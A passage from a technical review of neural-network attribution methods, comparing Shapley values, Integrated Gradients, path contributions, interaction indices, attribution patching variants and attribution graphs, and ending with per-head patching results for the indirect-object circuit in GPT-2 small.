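where Y(S) is the output with exactly the parts in S on, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list the conditions that single out this rule. Besides completeness, there are three:

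- Symmetry: two parts that make the same difference in every context receive the same value.
- Dummy: a part that never makes a difference receives 0.
- Additivity: if one output is the sum of two others, a part's value for it is the sum of its values for those two.

The last condition, additivity, is necessary because the others allow a rule that gives nothing to parts that never matter and divides the output equally among the rest. In SUM, which outputs 6A + 4B, this rule would give A and B 5 each. Additivity excludes it, because all of 6A belongs to A and all of 4B to B.

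In the fertiliser experiment on peas, nitrogen added 37.0 lb on its own, 10.8 lb after phosphate, 8.0 lb after potash and 11.6 lb after both. Nitrogen comes first in a third of the possible orders, last in another third, and second after phosphate or after potash in a sixth each. Averaging its contribution over these orders gives a Shapley value of 19.3 lb. The values for phosphate and potash are −1.1 lb and −9.5 lb, and before rounding the three sum to the joint effect of 8.8 lb. The Shapley value in effect divides each interaction equally among the factors involved, so the two fertilisers in each pairwise term get half of it each, and all three get a third of the three-way term.

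A patching experiment on one component has only two players, the component and its bypass, and therefore two orders. If the component joins first, the gain is its denoising effect. If it joins last, the gain is its noising effect. Its Shapley value is the average of the two:

φ = (noising effect + denoising effect) / 2 = denoising effect + interaction / 2

The bypass receives its own direct effect plus the other half of the interaction. By this rule, the mover head in GPT-2 small with a denoising effect of 2.58 and a noising effect of 0.29 would receive their average, about 1.4. If a researcher swaps the clean and corrupted inputs, the average changes sign but keeps its size, unlike the "pure" effect.

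However, these averages need not sum to the components' joint effect. In the three-part version of OR, each part has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 10, so each receives 5 and the total is 15 instead of 10. Each of these calculations treats the other two parts as a single player. Treating all three as separate players gives each part 3.3, but this also requires runs in which only some of the other parts are on. Each additional part doubles the number of runs, so in large networks researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders. Keinan and colleagues applied the approach to networks in 2004, in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*.

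### Integrated Gradients

The Shapley value compares runs in which each part is either fully on or fully off. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced for a network's inputs, instead moves all the inputs together from their baseline values to their actual ones. At each small step, the gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to each input. Multiplying an input's slope by its change and adding up the steps gives its contribution:

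IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, F is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. A smooth network is almost linear over a very small step, so the separate effects of the inputs sum to their joint effect. The contributions therefore sum to F(x) − F(x′).

In the smooth version of AND, with output 10 × A × B, both inputs equal α as α goes from 0 to 1 along the line. The slope in A's direction is 10α, which averages 5, so A and B receive 5 each. Using only the slope at the end of the line can miss an input's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, although x is responsible for the whole output.

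Integrated Gradients often agrees with the Shapley value, but not always. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients moves both inputs together along a straight line. The first input is the smaller one throughout, so it receives the whole output of 1. The Shapley value gives each input ½, because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

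They also prove that the straight line is the only single route from baseline to input that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) points out that an average over several routes can do this too, and the Shapley value is such an average. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and they give four new lists of conditions that only Integrated Gradients meets. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients are thus each the only rule to meet some list of conditions, and a researcher still has to choose between the lists.

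### From inputs to whole paths

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, apply the same idea to every path through a network. For one path, they multiply the slopes of its successive connections and add up the products along the line from baseline to input:

C(path) = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_{L−1}) × … × (∂A₁/∂A₀) × (∂A₀/∂α) dα

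Here A₀ is the input where the path starts, A₁ is the activation of the path's neuron in the first layer, and A_L is the output. By the chain rule, the network's total slope is the sum of these products over all paths, so all the paths' contributions sum to the change in output.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is equivalent to an earlier measure called influence paths. Their main addition to the definition is completeness at every level. A neuron's contribution is the sum over all paths through it, and an input's contribution is the sum over all paths that start from it, which equals the input's Integrated Gradients value.

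The first example is a network with two inputs, a and b. A hidden unit c multiplies them, and the output is d = a + b − ab. When the inputs are 0 or 1, d is their logical OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1. Each input has a direct path to d and another through c. The table compares three measures, using a baseline of zero.

| Path | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path | Path contribution |
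|---|---|---|---|
| a directly to d | a | a | a |
| a through c | −ab | 0 | −ab/2 |
| b through c | −ab | 0 | −ab/2 |
| b directly to d | b | b | b |
| Sum | a + b − 2ab | a + b | a + b − ab |

Removing either path through c makes the product zero, so the first measure counts the product twice. If only one of these paths remains, the product is also zero, so the second measure leaves it out. The path contributions count it once and give half to each path, because b grows from 0 to its full value along the line and so averages b/2 while a changes.

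Here the path contributions equal the Shapley values of the four paths. Liu and colleagues note that this happens whenever the output is multilinear in the paths' separate copies of the input, meaning it is a sum of products with no copy repeated within a product. In other networks the two may differ. Suppose one path carries 1 and another carries 2 into a unit that cubes their total, giving an output of 27. The path carrying 1 adds 1 to the output if it is included first and 19 if it is included last, so its Shapley value is the average, 10, and the other path's is 17. The path contributions are 9 and 18, in proportion to what the paths carry. Both divisions sum to 27.

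### An active neuron with a small contribution

Liu and colleagues used their method to find out why an active neuron can contribute little. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One neuron in the first layer is active on images of the digit 3 but adds almost nothing to the score for "3". This could be because the paths leading from it are weak, or because they are strong but cancel each other out.

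There are 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths from this neuron to the score for "3", one for each pair of neurons in the next two layers. Their total positive and negative contributions are about as large as when the neuron strongly raises the score for "9" or lowers the score for "8", but for "3" the two totals nearly cancel. The net contributions of single neurons in the next layer hide much of this cancellation, because a neuron there can have strong positive and negative paths that nearly cancel. Other neurons in that layer have small contributions because all their paths are weak.

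To compare the results with path patching, Liu and colleagues patched each of the 100 strongest of these paths in 3,001 contexts, with other first-layer neurons randomly left at their normal values or set to their baselines. The path contributions stayed close to the patching effects. Patching all the positive paths together, or all the negative ones, also changed the scores by about the amount the contributions predicted. In this network, the measure therefore predicts the results of actual interventions, even though its formula uses only small changes.

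The neuron is an extreme case, because the researchers chose it partly for the weak link between its activity and its contribution. They also examined the whole first layer in three networks trained from different random starting points. For each neuron, they divided the total size of the parts by the size of the net contribution. This ratio was about three times as large for full paths as for single connections. Splitting a contribution can never reduce the total size of its parts, so only the amount of the increase is informative about the network. For example, splitting +3 into +5 and −2 raises the total from 3 to 7.

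They found similar cancellation in a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images. For four object classes, they examined paths that pass through one attention head in block 1 and another in block 5. The positive and negative contributions of these paths were similar in size, so their sum was small. Most of the output came from paths that bypass the heads in block 1, whether or not they also bypass those in block 5.

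Paths that cancel may still be additive, as in CANCEL. The experiments therefore show that strong opposing contributions are common in these networks, but not how much each path depends on the others.

### Dependence on the baseline

As in patching, the result depends on the baseline. In the network d = a + b − ab with both inputs at 1, a baseline of zero for both inputs gives each path through c a contribution of −½. If the baseline is instead a = 1 and b = 0, only b changes. The path from b through c contributes −1, which cancels b's direct contribution of 1, and both paths from a contribute 0. The contributions still sum to the change in output, which is now zero.

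Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral baseline at which the output is close to zero, such as a black image. But there may be several reasonable choices. For the MNIST neuron, Liu and colleagues compared black, grey and white baselines with the average of all the images. The total positive and negative contributions and the list of strongest paths changed little, although the net contribution varied somewhat. On a few images, however, changing the baseline reversed the sign of almost every path's contribution. The neuron's activation on those images lay between its activations at the two baselines, so it rose from one baseline and fell from the other.

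### Equal shares for opposite mechanisms

An equal division does not show whether parts work together or duplicate each other, since A and B receive 5 each in both AND and OR. Someone who knows only these shares cannot tell whether removing A will lower the output by 10 or leave it unchanged.

A part can affect the output even when its contribution is zero. In the network d = a + b − ab with a = 1 and b = 2, the two paths from a contribute 1 and −1, so its total contribution is 0. But removing a raises the output from 1 to 2 when b is present and lowers it from 1 to 0 when b is absent, and these opposite effects average to zero.

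Liu and colleagues reply that a path contribution is "a representative statistic" of the path's effects over many contexts. That is a reasonable defence of using it to rank paths, and a researcher could also report the range of effects. But they thereby accept that the number is a summary, not an amount the path would produce in any particular context.

Kumar and colleagues raise a related problem for outputs that are products. When the output is the product of d inputs that vary independently around an average of zero, each input receives 1/d of the output, whatever its own value. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input receives ½. This division is defensible because setting either input to zero removes all of the output. But it does not help someone who wants to change the output, since raising the second input by 1 would add 10 and raising the first by 1 would add only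 0.1. Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity condition, which makes sense for a model that is itself a sum but which they see little reason to impose on other models.

Shapley values also depend on which parts the researcher counts separately. Suppose a network outputs 10 when A and at least one of two duplicates, B and C, are on, and 0 otherwise. If the researcher counts the duplicates as one component, the network is an AND of two components, and A's share is 5. If the researcher counts them separately, A's share is about 6.7, and B and C get about 1.7 each. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of an input feature can have the same effect. They discuss a proposal to average only over orders that place causes before their effects, but the result then depends on how much the researcher knows about the causes.

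Integrated Gradients avoids this problem. A smooth version of the same network has the output 10 × A × (B + C − BC). The method assigns 6.7 to A whether or not the researcher groups B with C, because a group's contribution is always the sum of its members' contributions. This consistency supports Liu and colleagues' emphasis on completeness at every level, since researchers disagree about whether heads, neurons or something else are the right units.

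Both methods evaluate networks in unusual states. The Shapley value requires combinations of components switched on and off that may never occur in normal use, and Kumar and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour on these combinations may be irrelevant to the case being studied. The other method uses small steps, which Liu and colleagues argue are less likely than one large replacement to push a network outside its normal range. But the line from a black image to a photograph still passes through dim images that the network may never have seen in training.

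*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further, proving that irrelevant inputs can receive larger Shapley values than relevant ones in functions whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. An input is relevant in this sense if it appears in at least one irreducible explanation, which is a set of conditions that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any condition were dropped. Ranking inputs by Shapley value can therefore draw attention to the wrong ones.

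### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can learn from contributions how a model behaves near a given input, such as whether the output would rise if one feature increased slightly, or whether the model responds to that feature at all. The main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that calculates Shapley values for input features.

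Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 10 at the actual input. Any complete method must give the feature a contribution of 10. But the output may rise steadily to 10 as the feature increases, or it may rise to 15 and be falling when it reaches 10. A further increase in the feature then raises the output in the first model and lowers it in the second, although the contribution is the same. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist for any two kinds of local behaviour that a user might want to tell apart. Their proof requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood where the behaviour is compared. It also requires the class of possible models to include suitable piecewise linear functions, as the class of neural networks of reasonable size does.

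They state the result in terms of two success rates. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first kind of behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting the second, each for the least favourable model. For any test based only on the contributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so the contributions guarantee nothing better than guessing.

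The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so contributions might still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but they were no better than guessing on the images.

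Defenders of completeness can reply that these tests concern small changes near the input, while a complete method divides the whole change from the baseline. In the example with one feature, that whole change is 10 for both models, so 10 is the correct contribution. The theorem also requires features that vary continuously or take more than a few values, so it does not apply directly to components that are only on or off. But a similar difficulty arises for those components. When both are on, they receive equal shares under AND and under OR, yet removing one changes the output of AND and not of OR. The theorem rules out relying on the contributions alone to predict the effect of an intervention, but it does not refute completeness as a way of accounting for an output.

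Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then testing the model directly. In one example, a user wants to know whether any of ten pixels in a watermark affects the output. Under an assumption about how fast the output can change, a test using about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect over 90% of the time and never give a false positive.

### Giving pairs a share of their own

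If pairs also get contributions, the contributions can still sum to the total without hiding the difference between AND and OR. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) does this by generalising the Shapley value. In the version that stops at pairs, each part's contribution is its effect when every other part is off. Each pair's contribution is its interaction, averaged over all orderings of the parts. In each ordering, the interaction is measured with the parts that come before both members on and the other parts off.

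For two parts, these terms are simply the two denoising effects and the interaction, whose sign distinguishes AND from OR.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend Integrated Gradients instead. A feature's contribution is itself a function of the inputs, so they apply Integrated Gradients a second time to find how much each input contributes to that contribution. Their method, Integrated Hessians, gives the pair i and j

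Γ(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × [∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ at x′ + αβ(x − x′)] dα dβ

For the smooth AND, 10 × A × B, the second derivative is 10 everywhere and the average of αβ is ¼, so Γ(A, B) is 2.5. Γ(B, A) is also 2.5, so the pair's total is 5. Each part keeps the remaining 2.5 of its original 5.

The table compares the methods on this pair and on the smooth OR, 10 × (A + B − AB). It also includes the older Shapley interaction index, which keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single parts and adds a term for the pair.

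| | AND: A, B, pair | Sum | OR: A, B, pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5, 5, none | 10 | 5, 5, none | 10 |
| Shapley interaction index | 5, 5, +10 | 20 | 5, 5, −10 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0, 0, +10 | 10 | 10, 10, −10 | 10 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2.5, 2.5, +5 | 10 | 7.5, 7.5, −5 | 10 |

The older index counts the interaction twice, once in the single values and once in the pair's term, so it isn't complete. The last two are complete but differ in what they assign to a single part. Janizek and colleagues call the single terms main effects, but in AND they give A a main effect of 2.5 even though A has no effect without B.

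An example shows why pair terms are useful. A transformer trained to judge reviews correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as positive, while a simpler network classified it as negative. Integrated Hessians gave a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in the transformer, but mostly negative interactions in the simpler network, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

Like the curvature formula for interactions, the method needs a smooth function. Many networks use units that are flat below zero and rise in a straight line above it, so Janizek and colleagues first replace these units with a smooth approximation.

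If an index has terms only for single parts and pairs, it must divide any interaction among three or more parts among those terms. In a three-part AND, the output is 10 if all three parts are on and 0 otherwise. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each of the three pairs 3.3, even though no pair produces anything without the third part. *Faith-Shap* (2022) chooses terms whose sums fit the outputs of all combinations as closely as possible, while requiring that all the terms together sum to the full output. It gives each pair 5 and each single part −1.7. When two parts are on and one is off, the true output is 0, but the Faith-Shap terms predict 1.7 and the Shapley-Taylor terms predict 3.3.

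A researcher can remove such errors by including larger sets, but this makes the list longer. The Shapley-Taylor index is the ordinary Shapley value if it stops at single parts. If it includes sets of every size, its terms are the ones that inclusion-exclusion gives, and it reports every interaction separately without dividing any of them.

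## The view that the network can be treated as additive near one input

Listing every interaction is impractical for a large network, and dividing the interactions among the parts hides what the parts do together. Researchers can avoid both problems by keeping changes small. When two parts of a smooth network each change by a tenth as much, their separate effects shrink about tenfold, but their interaction shrinks about a hundredfold because it depends on the product of the two changes. The network is therefore almost additive close to one input, and the slope of the output with respect to each part is enough to predict the effect of any small change.

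### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses these slopes to estimate the results of activation patching without patching each component. The researcher runs the network on the clean and corrupted inputs and saves every component's output. A backward pass, a calculation also used in training, then gives the gradient of the logit difference with respect to each of those outputs. For each component,

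estimated change = (its output in the other run − its output in this run) · gradient in this run

where "this run" is the one the researcher would have patched, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Gradients from the corrupted run estimate the results of denoising, as in Nanda's version, and gradients from the clean run estimate the results of noising.

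Attribution patching scores every component at once with three passes through the network. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching would be about 30,000 times faster.

The squaring example from the discussion of curvature shows the error. A component contributes 1 to a total, its bypass contributes 3, and later layers square the total. Both contribute 0 in the corrupted run. The slope at the clean total of 4 is 8, so the method predicts that noising the component will lower the output by 8. It actually falls by 16 − 9 = 7. The table also includes cases where the corrupted input is closer to the clean one, so that both parts change by only half or a tenth as much.

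| Size of the change | Component: estimated and actual loss | Bypass: estimated and actual loss | Both: estimated and actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8, 7 | 24, 15 | 32, 16 |
| Half | 4, 3.75 | 12, 9.75 | 16, 12 |
| A tenth | 0.8, 0.79 | 2.4, 2.31 | 3.2, 3.04 |

For both parts together, the estimate is twice the actual loss at full size but only about 5% too high at a tenth.

The first two estimates in each row sum to the third only because the method assumes additivity. In the smooth AND, 10 × A × B, the estimates for A and B are exactly right because the output is linear in each part when the other is fixed. But they sum to twice the joint effect, as the noising effects do. The estimates for individual parts can therefore match activation patching exactly even when the parts are not additive. Nanda himself considers the method badly suited to studying how several components combine.

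He also notes that the estimates add only within a layer. The estimates for the heads in one layer sum to the estimate for the whole layer. But a head's estimate includes its effect through later layers, so adding a later head's estimate can count the same effect twice. This happens even in a linear network such as RELAY, where A acts only through B. Noising A alone, B alone or both together has an effect of 10.

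Nanda tested the method on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were close to the patching results for the outputs of heads and most layers, but poor for the first MLP layer and for the whole residual stream. One reason is that each layer first normalises the stream by dividing it by a measure of its overall size, so a change counts as small only if it is small compared with the rest of the stream. Nanda therefore recommends using the method to find candidates, which the researcher then patches properly. This second step corrects high scores for unimportant components with one extra run each, but it can miss important components with low scores.

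### Saturation and cancellation

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for such missed components in Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters. They identified two common reasons why components are missed.

The first is saturated attention. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read, which gives each position an attention score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If only one key changes, that position's weight is an S-shaped function of its score, almost flat at both ends. Suppose the score, measured relative to the other positions, is 6 on the clean input and −2 on the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the fall is only 0.02.

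To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention weights with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the steps that follow. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 indirectly, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. GradDrop fixes this by making a separate estimate for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging the absolute values of these estimates. Dropping the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, which keeps the average well above 0.1. GradDrop needs about one extra backward pass per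 layer.

Some evidence suggests that cancellation was responsible. Kramár and colleagues highlight three of the neurons that GradDrop recovered. For two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled there.

Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest noising effects. Plain attribution patching did better than all the alternatives they tried, such as patching components in groups and then searching the groups with large effects. AtP*, the version with both fixes, found components that the plain version missed. For attention components, most of the improvement came from recalculating the weights. GradDrop helped less when the researchers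 averaged over many pairs of prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

Kramár and colleagues also tried two unrelated passages of text as the clean and corrupted inputs, and attribution patching did only somewhat worse. The inputs may therefore not need to be very similar for the method to rank small components usefully. But a good ranking is not enough to support the additive view, and they did not test how closely the estimates matched the sizes of the effects. They also used noising effects as the correct answer, so their test too would count a component as unimportant if backup components hid its loss.

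### Averaging gradients between two inputs

Circuit researchers often want to score the connections between components, called edges, as well as the components themselves. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads and layers, and Sun (2025) counts over 79,000 in the larger Gemma 2 2B in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. Syed, Rager and Conmy applied attribution patching to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and reported better results than all earlier automated methods. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores an edge by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

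EAP also misses edges where the gradient is close to zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore combine it with Integrated Gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token vectors of the two inputs in several proportions and averages the gradients:

score = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · average gradient at the receiver's input

They found that five blends were enough, so the method needs about five times as many gradient calculations as EAP.

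In the squaring example, the slope rises from 0 to 8 between the corrupted and clean inputs, so its average is 4. This assigns 4 to the component and 12 to the bypass, which sum to the total effect of 16. But the component's noising effect is 7, which is closer to the plain estimate of 8 than to 4. Averaging gradients divides the total change among the parts instead of measuring the effect of removing one.

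Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They built circuits from each method's highest-scoring edges, set all other edges to their corrupted values, and measured faithfulness, the fraction of the performance gap between clean and corrupted inputs that the circuit preserved. EAP-IG circuits were at least 0.2 more faithful than EAP circuits at every size on prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of". In the subject-verb agreement task, EAP circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave too low a score to an essential edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer.

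However, neither method matched activation patching on the indirect object task when the researchers scored edges by logit difference. Circuits based on real patching scores soon passed 0.8, while the other two stayed near 0.6. But on a task about categories, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", one version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit and the patching scores did not. Hanna and colleagues warn that this circuit may have reached its high score by leaving out heads that hurt performance.

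Better estimates of patching effects do not fully explain why EAP-IG outperformed EAP. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with activation patching scores than EAP's did, but their total error was not consistently lower. They did match activation patching more closely on which few dozen edges mattered most.

These experiments used models that are now old and small, and Kramár and colleagues could not rule out different behaviour in the largest models. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which concerns editing the knowledge in language models, still uses EAP-IG rather than EAP because of saturation, the same reason Hanna and colleagues gave. This is evidence that researchers still find the method useful, but it does not show how its accuracy compares with that of newer methods.

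### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a substitute for the network in which the direct effects between parts are linear for one prompt. They deal with the three main nonlinear steps as follows:

- They train a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. It consists of up to 30 million units called features, of which only around a hundred are active at each position. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the reconstructed MLP outputs from that layer onwards.
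- They record the attention weights on the prompt and keep them fixed, so each head computes a fixed weighted sum of what it reads.
- They also fix the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide the stream.

The features don't reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, so the researchers add the remaining errors as constants. The substitute's output on this prompt is then identical to the model's. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is

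edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

where the weight combines all the linear routes between the two features. The edges into a feature, including those from tokens and error terms, sum to its total input. An attribution graph shows these edges, usually after the researcher has removed the less important ones.

For example, a small 18-layer language model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the first letter of each word, and these lead to features for saying "DAG".

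The sums are exact for this prompt, but they do not show what would happen if a feature were removed. A feature becomes active only if its total input exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4 and two earlier features each supply 3. The graph shows two equal edges that sum to 6, but removing either earlier feature leaves an input of 3 and switches the later feature off. The later feature therefore needs both inputs to be active, as in a logical AND.

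Ameisen and colleagues therefore compare their graphs with interventions on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. When they made the same change in the substitute and the original model, the results one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The researchers suspect that fixing the normalisation may be why the sizes of the effects differed so much.

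### What fixed attention leaves out

An attribution graph traces information that moves between positions, but it does not show why a head attended to one position instead of another. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which an induction head completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not that the head found it by matching "Aunt". When a model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also does not show how it recognised 1945 as the correct option. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

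Graphs also show only active features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger language model made by Anthropic, has features that represent being unable to answer. Other features suppress these when a question is about someone well known. The model may answer because the "unable to answer" features are inactive, but a graph of active features omits them.

Researchers still hold attention fixed in 2026. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) holds the attention, normalisation and MLP nonlinearities constant in its graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to an image generator and leaves the causes of the generator's attention weights to future work, calling this a harder problem.

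### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Attention scores do not split into contributions from single features, because they multiply information from two positions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the score as

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + bias terms

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query position, and qᵢ is the query vector that the head computes from this feature. Likewise, zⱼ and kⱼ are the activation and key vector of feature j at the key position, and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The formula treats normalisation as fixed.

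In the "Aunt Sally" example, feature i could represent "this word is Aunt" and feature j "the previous word was Aunt". Their term is large when both are active and zero when either is absent, as in the smooth AND. The formula assigns the term to the pair without dividing it between the two features. Researchers explaining attention therefore go back to measuring interactions as separate effects. This makes the explanation larger, since a hundred active features at each of two positions form 10,000 pairs for a single head.

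Several recent methods follow this approach. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends attribution graphs to explain attention in terms of feature interactions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) attributes attention scores to the features it finds and reports how much of each score those features leave unexplained. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the weights that produce queries and keys into simple pieces, then measures how strongly each pair of pieces can interact in general and how strongly they interact on a particular input.

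Another option is to change the network. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model so that its heads attend to fewer positions. In this model, 90% of the attribution score of an edge between features came from, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2.

The formula for pairs of features applies to the attention score before softmax. A pair's effect on the final attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, and may be close to zero if the head is saturated.

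### Checking the approximation

A researcher can treat separate estimates as additive contributions only if two conditions hold. First, the output must change almost linearly as each component moves between its two values, or the estimates will be wrong. Second, the slope for each component must stay nearly the same when the others change, or even correct estimates will not sum to the joint effect. The smooth AND meets only the first condition.

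To test the first condition, a researcher can patch the highest-scoring components and a random sample of the others, since patching only the highest-scoring ones would never reveal a component that the scores missed. They can also make half of each change and check whether the effect is about half as large. Comparing the gradients in the clean and corrupted runs takes less computation but can mislead. For example, if an attention weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0, its slope may be close to zero in both runs.

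Kramár and colleagues also propose a statistical check for missed components. The researcher patches random subsets of the low-scoring components and compares the average effect of subsets with and without a given component. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the size of any missed effect. But the check relies on effects within a subset roughly adding, so strong interactions could make the limit unreliable.

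Testing the second condition requires patching several components together and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The simplest test uses components in the same layer, because components in different layers can fail it just because later ones pass on the effects of earlier ones, as in RELAY. If the two results match closely, the scores of those components can be added for that pair of inputs, but a more distant corrupted input needs a new test.

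## Does a component's score depend on the state of the rest of the network?

The most detailed test of how much a component's effect depends on the other components in a trained model uses the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Researchers had already worked out by hand what many of the model's attention heads do in this task.

### The name-completion circuit

Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

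Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that take part in this task:

| Group | Number of heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" with the name before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use this mark at the second "John" to detect the repetition |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect the repetition directly, by attending from the second "John" to the first |
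| Inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the result to the end of the sentence and turn the mover heads away from "John" |
| Mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative mover heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the main mover heads are missing |

The researchers tested whether the mover heads copy names by calculating what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested the role of repetition by adding a sentence that mentions "Mary" again. The model then scored the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of "John" slightly reduced errors.

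The model kept 87% of its logit difference when the researchers disabled every attention head outside the circuit. They left the MLP layers intact throughout, so this account covers only the attention heads.

The corrupted inputs use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". They keep the same grammar, but no name repeats and none of the original names appear.

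### Two scores for each head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the noising and denoising effects of all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of sentences, each pairing a clean sentence with a three-name sentence from the same template. The table shows ten of the heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
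| L9H6 | Mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H0 | Mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 |
| L7H9 | Inhibition | +0.197 | +0.794 | +0.991 |
| L8H6 | Inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |
| L11H10 | Negative mover | −0.849 | +0.021 | −0.828 |

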